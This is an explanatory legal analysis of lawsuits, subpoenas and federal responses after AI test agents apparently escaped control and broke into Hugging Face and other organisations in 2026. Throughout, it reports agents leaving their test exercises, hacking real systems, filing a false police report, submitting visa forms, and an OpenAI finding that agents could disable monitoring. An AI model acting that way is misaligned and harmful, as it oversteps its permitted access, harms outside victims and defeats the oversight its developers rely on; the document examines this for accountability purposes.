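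The drawback of this choice is that a judgment under the UCL would do much less to clarify whether a developer can be guilty of hacking. The state could raise that question by alleging a CDAFA violation as the "unlawful" practice, as LASST has done, but it would then have to prove knowledge.

### Lead paint and opioids

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. The traditional examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. California's Civil Code requires the nuisance to affect a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time, and lets public officials ask a court to end it.

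States have tried to extend the idea to harmful products, with mixed results. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for home interiors decades earlier despite knowing it endangered children. The trial judge had ordered them to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for removing the paint. The appeals court limited the order to houses built before 1951, and the companies settled in 2019 for $305 million.

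The Oklahoma Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in an opioid case. In 2021 it voted five to one to reverse a trial judge's order that Johnson & Johnson pay $465 million for its part in the state's addiction crisis. The court reasoned that selling a legal product rarely violates a public right, that the company lost control of the pills once it sold them, and that upholding the judgment might leave manufacturers liable forever.

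Bonta's case is stronger than either of these in one way. The paint and drug companies sold products that other people used, while OpenAI ran the agents itself, on its own computers, and could have switched them off. Oklahoma's objection about control therefore has little force here. OpenAI did lose control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but the state's complaint is based on that loss of control.

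Liability in the lead paint case also required that the companies actually knew of the danger, not just that they should have known. If a court applies that standard to OpenAI, the state can point to the earlier escapes and to nearly a decade of the company's warnings about AI cyberattacks.

It will be harder for the state to identify a public right. The Oklahoma court understood public rights as rights to things that everybody shares, such as air, water and roads. Hugging Face's servers belong to one company, and its right not to be hacked is a private one. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet. The lead paint ruling helps him because the court found a public interest in safe housing for children even though the paint was on the walls of private houses. But that paint was in a vast number of homes, whereas OpenAI's known intrusions involve perhaps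 a few dozen organisations.

The state must also show that there is an ongoing danger to stop. The attack on Hugging Face ended in July, whereas lead paint stays on a wall until somebody removes it, so Bonta has to argue that the danger lies in how OpenAI runs its tests. Courts have accepted similar arguments. In the nineteenth century, judges treated gunpowder stored in a crowded town as a nuisance even when it had not exploded. According to Headwaters Wire, the state notes that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25 and ended it on October 1. Six days is not long to rebuild a safety programme, although OpenAI had been working on its safeguards since July.

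A judge may also worry that if creating a risk to the internet is enough for a public nuisance, the state could sue much of the software industry. Companies ship software with security flaws every day, and criminals use those flaws to break into computers. A court could avoid this by limiting the claim to companies that run hacking agents themselves and have already seen them escape. The narrower claim might succeed, but no appeals court appears to have approved anything like it.

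### How much OpenAI might have to pay

The UCL allows a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, but does not define what a violation is. The total therefore depends heavily on what the judge decides to count:

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty for one defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Each day the agents were inside Hugging Face | 3 | $7,500 |
| Each Hugging Face server on which they ran code | 41 | $102,500 |
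| Each loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million |
| Each action the agents took in the attack | 17,600 | $44 million |

The state wants each defendant to pay the penalty separately, according to Headwaters Wire. With two named defendants, the total could be $400,000 for 80 incidents or $88 million for 17,600 actions.

The highest figure in the table is unlikely. Many of the 17,600 actions were probably small steps, and it would be odd for a developer to owe ten times as much because its agent tried ten passwords instead of guessing correctly the first time. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar method of counting violations in *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about dishonest encyclopaedia salesmen. It counted the number of customers deceived, not the number of lies told to each. By that reasoning, the Hugging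 Face attack might be a single violation.

OpenAI's statements about safety could cost it far more. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set a penalty of $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 deceptive communications. If the state proved that 200,000 Californians had received a misleading statement from OpenAI about its testing, the penalty at the same rate would be $250 million.

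A judge could set a much lower rate, because $2,500 is the maximum. The UCL requires the court to consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and the defendant's assets. The state and federal constitutions also forbid excessive fines.

The state is also asking for disgorgement, which means giving up profits made through unlawful conduct. It is not obvious how to calculate those profits, since nobody paid OpenAI to attack Hugging Face. The state might claim the money OpenAI saved by not monitoring its tests properly, or a share of its income from models that the tests helped it release. That share could be very large, but the state would have difficulty proving how much of the income came from the unsafe part of the testing.

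An injunction may matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. Each intentional violation of an injunction can cost up to $6,000, and each day of continuing conduct counts as a separate violation. A detailed order could also delay the training and release of new models, which might cost much more than any fine for 80 incidents.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the state appeared to be singling out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals.

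OpenAI is right that the problem is wider than one company. According to Johnson, METR and similar groups have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. The test break-ins at Anthropic, Meta and Google also suggest that the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

But this is a weak legal defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time. The federal appeals court in New York held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI would also find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable if every lab had already identified the danger.

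The argument is stronger when applied to the remedy. If only OpenAI has to slow its tests, its competitors gain an advantage, and some of them may be no more careful than OpenAI. A judge could reasonably prefer to order precautions that the rest of the industry could also follow.

The new safeguards matter to the injunction too, because a court won't normally forbid conduct that is unlikely to happen again. OpenAI would have to show that they work. Bonta will cite OpenAI's October report that agents could disable monitoring, and its finding, in a research report published about a month later, that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

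### A third lawsuit and the next steps

On November 12, four days before the state sued, another group of nonprofits, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, filed a much more ambitious case in the same court. The defendants are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. The plaintiffs want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). LASST's founder is one of their lawyers.

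Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on the UCL and describes further incidents. Agents allegedly tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall around Georgia's vote-count data. The last two incidents involved Anthropic's models. Like LASST, the plaintiffs face the obstacle of having to show that they lost money or property. They are also asking for much more than LASST. A judge might order OpenAI to monitor its tests, but is far less likely to stop five companies from developing their main products.

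None of the three cases appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond, so OpenAI's response to the state would not have been due before mid-December. OpenAI will probably begin with a demurrer, which asks the judge to dismiss a claim that would fail even if every alleged fact were true. The obvious issues for it to challenge are LASST's standing to sue and the state's public nuisance claim. Even if the judge dismissed the nuisance claim, the state's claim about misleading safety statements could continue.

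## The federal government's response

The federal government has responded to the break-ins of 2026 mainly with statements, inquiries and voluntary commitments. As far as is publicly known, by early December federal prosecutors had not charged any AI developer over a break-in or announced a criminal investigation of any developer.

Five months is not long for a hacking case. The difficulty of proving intent could explain the lack of charges without any political interference, but it wouldn't explain a failure to investigate. There is good evidence that the industry influenced the government's voluntary rules, but much less evidence that it influenced decisions about prosecution.

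### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the executive order on June 2, 2026, more than five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Section 4 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer. It names the CFAA and the federal laws on identity fraud and wire fraud. The order creates no new crimes, as the law firm Linklaters noted in *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. It mostly affects which cases get investigators and lawyers first.

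It is less clear whether Section 4 is aimed at developers. The order covers only people who use AI to access computers "illegally", and whether OpenAI did so depends on its intent. Cohen and colleagues therefore go too far when they warn that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face liability that did not exist a few months earlier. The section's title, "Protection Against Criminal Actors", also suggests that its drafters meant outsiders. But Section 4 applies to "anyone", so prosecutors can't cite it as a reason to spare developers.

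The rest of the order is friendly to the industry. It promises not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Developers may volunteer to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. An AI developer can be the source of both, which makes prosecuting it awkward.

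### What the FBI and the Justice Department have said

The FBI declined to comment two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). At a hearing in mid-September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, questioned FBI Director Kash Patel about the break-ins. Patel answered that the bureau needed to pursue people who created models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act", according to ABC News. He added that it couldn't punish people who had lawfully created something that a criminal then took and changed.

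Patel's test is narrower than the law, because liability under the CFAA doesn't depend on why somebody built a tool. Engineers who watched a lawfully built model break into a hospital and let it continue could still be guilty. Patel's point about criminals reasonably addresses misuse, but no criminal took OpenAI's model before it attacked Hugging Face. If FBI agents followed his answer literally, they would not investigate OpenAI and would not learn whether anyone there knew more than the company has disclosed.

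On September 15, Attorney General Todd Blanche told reporters that "if anybody associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that" (Reuters, *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations*, 2026). He also said that regulating AI was not his department's job. Two weeks later he rejected calls for new AI laws (Charles, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*, 2026). These statements commit him to little, because whether OpenAI violated criminal law is disputed and he did not say what evidence would lead him to investigate.

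On December 3, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors will evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "SI", short for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that, under the nine-page memo, AI behaviour that nobody planned does not by itself make a company criminally liable. Prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness. They may give a company credit for a serious compliance programme even if it failed, especially if the company found the problem in time to fix it and reported it.

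The memo mostly helps OpenAI, but parts of it could hurt the company. Under the memo, instructions to "follow the law" are not enough to show that a programme works. OpenAI told its agents to use only the flaw specified in each exercise, and it would need to show that it had done more than that. Prosecutors will also ask how managers learn of incidents and respond to them, which could draw attention to OpenAI's decision in June to let the test continue after an alarm.

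### Senator Hawley's inquiry

Hawley opened a congressional inquiry before he questioned Patel. In a September 9 letter to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, he cited "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack By Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). He put 16 questions to Altman (TechSpot, *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*) and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee is conducting the inquiry (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*).

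Congress cannot charge anyone with a crime, but it can investigate who knew what. A committee can demand documents and testimony without first showing that someone probably broke the law, and can pass what it finds to the Justice Department. An executive who knowingly gave Congress a false answer about the June alarm could be prosecuted for that answer, even if the break-in was not a crime.

OpenAI can decline to answer the letter unless the committee issues a subpoena. Democrats will control the Senate's committees from January 2027, so they will decide how far the inquiry goes.

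### The White House accord and the reporting rule

On September 29, leading AI companies sent representatives to the White House to sign a pledge to police themselves. Trump compared it to a constitution, but the companies were already doing much of what they pledged, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). The pledge is not legally binding. It commits the companies to more internal oversight and to independent audits, according to *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies would have to make the commitments more specific.

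An independent audit might well have prevented some of the test break-ins, since a competent auditor would check whether a test machine could reach the internet. But ignoring the accord doesn't by itself make a company liable to hacking victims.

Ten days later the White House took a firmer tone. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The department processed none of them, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems. The president's new Super Intelligence Force responded that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy the harm, which it called "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

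The force cited national security and a memorandum of understanding with the companies, but it didn't say what would happen to a company that didn't report. A statement to the press can't create a legal duty, and Congress has not passed a law requiring such reports. The government could still punish a company, for example by refusing to buy its models.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC is the only federal enforcement agency known to be formally investigating the developers. It confirmed its investigation on September 30, one day after the companies signed the accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). The attack on Hugging Face did not prompt the investigation, which Walker reports was under way before OpenAI's announcement in July.

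On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas. Each was more than 50 pages long and requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to a source quoted by Curi (2026) in *Scoop*. The FTC also plans to make executives testify. A spokesperson confirmed the demands to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

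Under the law the FTC enforces, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The request for marketing materials suggests the agency may compare what the companies told customers about safety with what happened in their tests, as California's attorney general is doing.

A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC bring an unfairness claim against a hotel chain after hackers stole guests' card details. Those guests were Wyndham's customers, but most of the known victims of the test break-ins were organisations uninvolved in the test. The FTC sometimes treats small businesses as consumers, but a deception claim would probably be easier to prove.

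Even if the FTC wins, a company's first violation often leads to an order and no fine. Congress banned unfair and deceptive practices in very general terms because it could not list every possible abuse. Fining a company for breaking a rule that nobody had spelled out would be harsh, so the agency normally begins with an order that tells the company what to do. If the company disobeys, the FTC can seek a civil penalty of about $53,000 for each violation. Facebook, for example, paid nothing when it settled charges in 2012 that it had deceived users about their privacy, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order.

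The FTC used to ask federal courts to order first-time offenders to return money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision the agency had relied on did not allow this. The agency can still seek fines for a first offence if a company breaks certain rules, such as those on children's privacy, but it has no such rule on hacking by AI agents.

An FTC order could still change how developers run their tests. Such orders commonly last 20 years, and one could require OpenAI to monitor every hacking test and stop any in which an agent escapes. Another escape might then be expensive for OpenAI. The order would have to be specific, because in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018) an appeals court threw out an order that required a medical laboratory to have "reasonable" data security without defining the term.

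The FTC could also give the White House accord some legal force. If a company tells its customers that it follows the accord and then doesn't, the agency can treat that as deception.

### How long earlier cases took

The table compares the Hugging Face attack with two prosecutions and one civil lawsuit, to help readers judge critics' claim that the federal response has been slow.

| Case | Intrusion | Charge or lawsuit | Time taken | Conviction or ruling on liability |
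|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (criminal) | November 1988 | July 1989 | Almost 9 months | January 1990 |
| Uber's security chief (criminal) | Autumn 2016 | August 2020 | Almost 4 years | October 2022 |
| *WhatsApp v. NSO* (civil) | April and May 2019 | October 2019 | About 5 months | December 2024 |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 2026 | No federal charge known | Almost 5 months so far | None |

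Even the Morris indictment took almost nine months, although reporters had identified him within days and he had released the worm on purpose.

The Uber case took longer partly because the company hid the break-in for a year. Two hackers had stolen data on 57 million customers and drivers. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, arranged to pay them $100,000 and have them sign agreements to keep quiet. He did not tell the FTC, which was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. New management disclosed the theft in November 2017, and prosecutors charged Sullivan almost three years later. A jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation.

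Prosecutors never accused Sullivan of hacking. His case matters for AI developers because the FTC is now investigating two of them, and an executive who had no criminal role in a break-in could commit a crime by hiding records of it from the agency. If federal prosecutors ever charge someone at an AI developer over these incidents, concealment might be easier to prove than intentional access. Unlike Sullivan, OpenAI has so far disclosed its agents' attack, publishing a detailed account of it.

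*WhatsApp v. NSO* shows how slow a case can be even when the victim sues promptly. NSO, an Israeli company, used WhatsApp's servers to send spyware to about 1,400 phones. It spent more than three years arguing that it had immunity because it worked for foreign governments, and then failed to comply with a court order to hand over the spyware's source code. A judge eventually held it liable under the CFAA and California's CDAFA. In May 2025 a jury awarded about $168 million, but the judge later cut most of it.

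By these standards, five months without a federal charge is not unusual. The lack of any sign of a criminal investigation is harder to judge because the Justice Department usually doesn't confirm its investigations, and grand juries, which approve federal felony charges, work in secret.

### Legal reasons for the delay

The main reason is that it is difficult to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. Under the Justice Department's principles, prosecutors should bring a charge only if they expect to have enough admissible evidence to convict.

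OpenAI holds most of the evidence about what its staff knew. This is less of an obstacle for prosecutors than for Hugging Face, because a grand jury can demand documents before anyone files a case. But OpenAI can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, which may include parts of its internal investigation.

Employees could fill some of the gaps. OpenAI has fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Duball summarises. One said they had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood Research during the review of the attack. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. A prosecutor would want to interview them whether or not that is true, and their dismissal may discourage colleagues from speaking to outsiders.

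The technical work is also considerable. By September 30 OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about its models' behaviour. Walker reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential incidents. Someone has to determine which of these were break-ins and which were harmless. But a prosecutor doesn't need to understand all of them to investigate OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on July 7. That decision involved a limited number of people and about three days of messages, so technical complexity explains a delay of months better than a delay of years.

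There is no precedent on intent in AI break-ins, which gives prosecutors another reason to be careful. If they lost a weak case against OpenAI, the ruling might protect a later developer whose engineers had watched a break-in and let it continue. Prosecutors might sensibly wait for a stronger case like that one.

These legal difficulties explain why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI. They don't explain why prosecutors would decline to investigate, since an investigation is meant to find out whether there is proof of intent. If the FBI never asked for OpenAI's internal messages, the legal difficulties would be a poor excuse, and political explanations would become more plausible.

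### Prosecutors' discretion and the White House

Courts almost never review a decision not to prosecute, and prosecutors don't have to explain it. Outsiders would therefore have trouble telling whether prosecutors declined a case for lack of evidence or to please the president.

There are reasons to worry about this Justice Department's independence. Blanche was Trump's defence lawyer before he joined it. In September 2025 Trump publicly urged then attorney general Pam Bondi to prosecute the former FBI director James Comey. A grand jury indicted Comey five days later, though a judge dismissed the case that November because the prosecutor had been unlawfully appointed. So Trump is willing to tell prosecutors whom to charge, but he does not appear to have publicly told them to spare an AI developer.

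The White House also has channels for influencing AI cases. In November the Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement on AI. The group is also the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson co-chairs that force, so he helps set the president's policy on AI companies while his agency investigates two of them. This arrangement has an innocent reason, since several agencies deal with the same incidents and need to share information. No public evidence shows that anyone has used these channels to stop a case.

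### Industry's part in the accord

The best evidence of influence concerns the accord. Duball cites a Semafor report in which people familiar with the drafting said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, circulated a preliminary version before Trump met the heads of the AI companies. Zuckerberg had discussed it days earlier with House Speaker Mike Johnson and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Zuckerberg was helping to write rules for a problem his own company had, since one of Meta's models had broken into another company during a test that year.

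The accord is a voluntary pledge that an industry executive helped to write. Companies usually help to draft such pledges, because a pledge is useless if nobody signs it. According to Smalley, the Justice Department's December memo cites the accord when it describes the controls that companies should have. The accord may therefore affect how prosecutors judge the industry. The effect is probably small, since these are controls any compliance lawyer would recommend, such as detecting problems quickly and fixing them.

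### The government's reliance on AI companies

The government needs the companies it might prosecute. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Executive Order 14409 also depends on developers volunteering their models for security checks, and a developer facing an indictment might be less willing to help. In September Blanche said the United States must not lose the AI race to China, according to IANS's *US cannot lose AI race to China* (2026). He promised to act against theft by Chinese companies and individuals.

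The government's reliance on AI companies gives it a motive for leniency. It has been lenient with important suppliers before. Boeing, a major defence contractor, avoided trial over two fatal 737 MAX crashes through agreements with the Justice Department. But nobody has shown that reliance affected a decision about an AI break-in. Leniency can also be legitimate, because a conviction can shut a company out of government contracts, which may harm the public more than it punishes the people responsible. That is an argument for charging individuals or negotiating penalties, but not for refusing to investigate.

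### Lobbying and donations

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political group that supports Trump. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

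No public evidence connects the Brockmans' $25 million donation to any decision about the Hugging Face incident, which happened the following year. Donors who give that much can expect the chance to make their case, but Trump already opposed strict AI regulation and had revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The Brockmans may have given because they agreed with him.

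The administration has also opposed some of the industry's requests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for an exemption from liability and that he opposed it, ABC News reported. The companies also sought an exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow development together. The administration dismissed this as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. These refusals suggest that donations have not bought the companies general protection, though they do not rule out a favour to one company in one case.

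### Blanche's crypto memo

In April 2025 Blanche, then deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to stop pursuing cryptocurrency exchanges and similar services for their users' actions or for unwitting regulatory violations. He wrote that the Justice Department was not a regulator of digital assets and disbanded its cryptocurrency enforcement team. He has since said much the same about regulating AI.

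The memo is good evidence of how Blanche thinks. He wrote it more than a year before the break-ins, so he is less likely to have invented his position to protect OpenAI. The innocent explanation for the memo is that he believes, as the Supreme Court has often held in civil cases, that a company isn't responsible for its customers' crimes merely because it knows about them. A less flattering explanation, which could also be true, is that Trump promised to help the crypto industry, accepted its donations and had family businesses in it.

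Applying the same policy to AI would protect Anthropic from charges over a hacker's use of Claude against Mexican government agencies. The policy would not obviously protect OpenAI, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no outside user. The crypto memo did not end every prosecution. That August a jury convicted Roman Storm, a developer of the crypto-mixing service Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

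### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic get equal treatment

The administration has clashed publicly with Anthropic. In February 2026, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The dispute continued into June, when parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026). These events are evidence of unequal treatment, but they concern military contracts.

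The response to the visa forms is more relevant. The Super Intelligence Force publicly accused Anthropic of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Two weeks earlier, it had emerged that OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised access to US government websites. That sounds more serious than filling in a public form, yet the force does not appear to have rebuked OpenAI similarly. This may be because Trump had only just announced plans for the force when the OpenAI news emerged, whereas Anthropic reported its incidents to the force directly. The new reporting rule also applied to every company.

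Formal investigations show little sign of unequal treatment. The FTC sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day, and Hawley's letter went to OpenAI. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's probe also covers METR, the nonprofit that documented the attack on Hugging Face. Investigating METR could discourage outsiders from examining AI companies, though the agency may simply want METR's evidence.

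Criminal charges would be a better test of whether the government is treating the two companies evenly. The public evidence of recklessness is stronger against OpenAI than against Anthropic. If prosecutors charged Anthropic over its test break-ins but did not charge OpenAI, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation.

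## Other states' investigations and the dispute over federal limits

Only California is known to have sued over the Hugging Face attack, but other states are investigating it. Alabama and Delaware have subpoenaed OpenAI, and fifteen states have told the company to keep its records.

No federal law prevents these state investigations. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to limit state regulation of AI, but its main measure, an executive order from December 2025, is aimed at laws written for AI, while the states are relying mostly on older consumer protection and nonprofit laws. Congress could still stop the investigations, depending on the wording of a bill it hasn't yet passed.

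### The letter from fifteen states

On August 3, 2026, fifteen attorneys general told Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in a letter that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Brenna Bird of Iowa led the group, and her office sent the letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). All fifteen were Republicans, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, and they did not announce a lawsuit.

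They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including anything about earlier break-ins by its models, and not to punish whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly.

Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, signed the same letter but announced his participation separately. His office's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, lists Alaska in the coalition, apparently by mistake for Arkansas, whose attorney general signed.

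The demand to preserve records matters most legally, because after this letter OpenAI could hardly claim it did not expect a lawsuit. If it deleted the messages its staff exchanged before restarting the tests on July 7, a judge could fine it or let a jury assume that the messages were damaging. The demand to stop testing is not legally binding unless a court orders it.

Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said in her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) that "the AI weaponized itself". If Iowa ever sues, it should drop this language, because it suggests that nobody at OpenAI was responsible. California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own, but it doesn't apply in Iowa's courts.

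### Alabama's subpoena

Of the fifteen states, only Alabama is known to have followed the letter with a subpoena over the attack. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, is investigating whether OpenAI violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains sixteen requests. In one, the office asks OpenAI to identify everyone at the company who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* pointed out that the request has no date limit.

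Those names would help anyone trying to prove that OpenAI ignored warnings. But employees may be less willing to complain if their names could end up in a state investigation, especially after OpenAI fired three safety employees.

The investigation is weakest in its connection to Alabama. None of the sixteen requests mentions the state's consumers, and a break-in at another company does not by itself deceive anyone. Marshall would probably need evidence that OpenAI's statements about safe testing misled people in Alabama who used its products. California's strongest claim against OpenAI is similar.

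OpenAI had until September 14 to respond, and neither side appears to have said publicly what OpenAI handed over. Ashley Taylor, a partner at Troutman Pepper Locke, expects Alabama to share the answers with other states, according to the law firm's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack*. Fifteen offices could then look for violations of their own laws, although only one had demanded the documents.

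### Delaware, California and the restructuring agreements

Delaware has also served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (November 2, 2026). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, has authority that Marshall lacks, because a Delaware nonprofit controls OpenAI's business. She represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity" according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has similar authority because the nonprofit holds charitable assets in his state.

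Both used this power in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. They agreed not to object in return for commitments. Several could matter in a case about test break-ins:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A committee of the nonprofit's board oversees safety in the development and release of models, and can halt a release.
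- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings.
- Senior people at the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and OpenAI must give his office timely information about its operations.

The last commitment is in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and the first three are in both states' terms.

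Because of these commitments, Jennings and Bonta can ask whether OpenAI's directors did their job even if no customer was deceived. If the safety committee's minutes showed that it had heard about the June escape but approved the July 7 restart to avoid delaying a product, that would be strong evidence that the directors had put profit ahead of safety. It would not make OpenAI guilty of hacking, since nobody would have intended a break-in. If the committee had never heard about the escape, the states could ask why its oversight had failed.

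Bonta can also ask what OpenAI told his own office. If its executives met his staff in June and did not mention the escapes that began in May, he could argue that they did not provide timely information. It is not publicly known whether such a meeting took place.

The California agreement sets no penalty for breaking a commitment and doesn't specify how OpenAI should run its tests. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, where Bonta has already sued, and both sides keep their rights in other cases. The July attack is unlikely to lead to a reversal of the restructuring, because Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having told him all the material facts, and the known escapes began more than six months after he signed.

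Some experts doubted from the start that the nonprofit would really control the company, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. The subpoenas may help settle that question by revealing whether the safety committee ever restrained the company's testing.

### Whether the investigations are partisan

No Democrat signed the August letter, but Bonta and Jennings are Democrats, so officials of both parties are investigating the same attack.

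State attorneys general have also worked together. In June 2026, before the attack, 42 of them subpoenaed OpenAI about its business practices and user safety, according to TRT World's *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety*. The group included both Republicans and Democrats, since neither party holds 42 of these offices. The Republicans were acting against the preference of a Republican president, who has resisted calls for stricter oversight of AI.

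Political ambition may explain the attorneys general's actions better than party does. Forty-three states elect their attorneys general, and many of them later run for higher office. Four of the fifteen signatories, from Alabama, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Texas, had entered 2026 races for governor or the US Senate. A letter to Altman takes little effort and attracts national coverage. Bonta's lawsuit fits this explanation less well, since he filed it thirteen days after the November elections.

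An ambitious official can still bring a good case, and a court will judge the evidence whatever the official's motive. The greater danger is that publicity determines which companies the states pursue. The letter, the subpoenas from Alabama and Delaware, and California's lawsuit all target OpenAI, although models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also broke into real organisations. A reasonable explanation is that OpenAI's agents did more and OpenAI had more warning.

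### How Washington could stop a state case

Congress has the most powerful method, since it can preempt state law. Two Supreme Court cases show how much a statute's wording matters.

In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that state attorneys general could not use general consumer-protection laws against misleading advertisements for air fares. Federal law barred states from enforcing any law "relating to" airline rates, routes or services, and the Court held that this included general laws. Stranded passengers who sued CrowdStrike later lost under the same federal statute.

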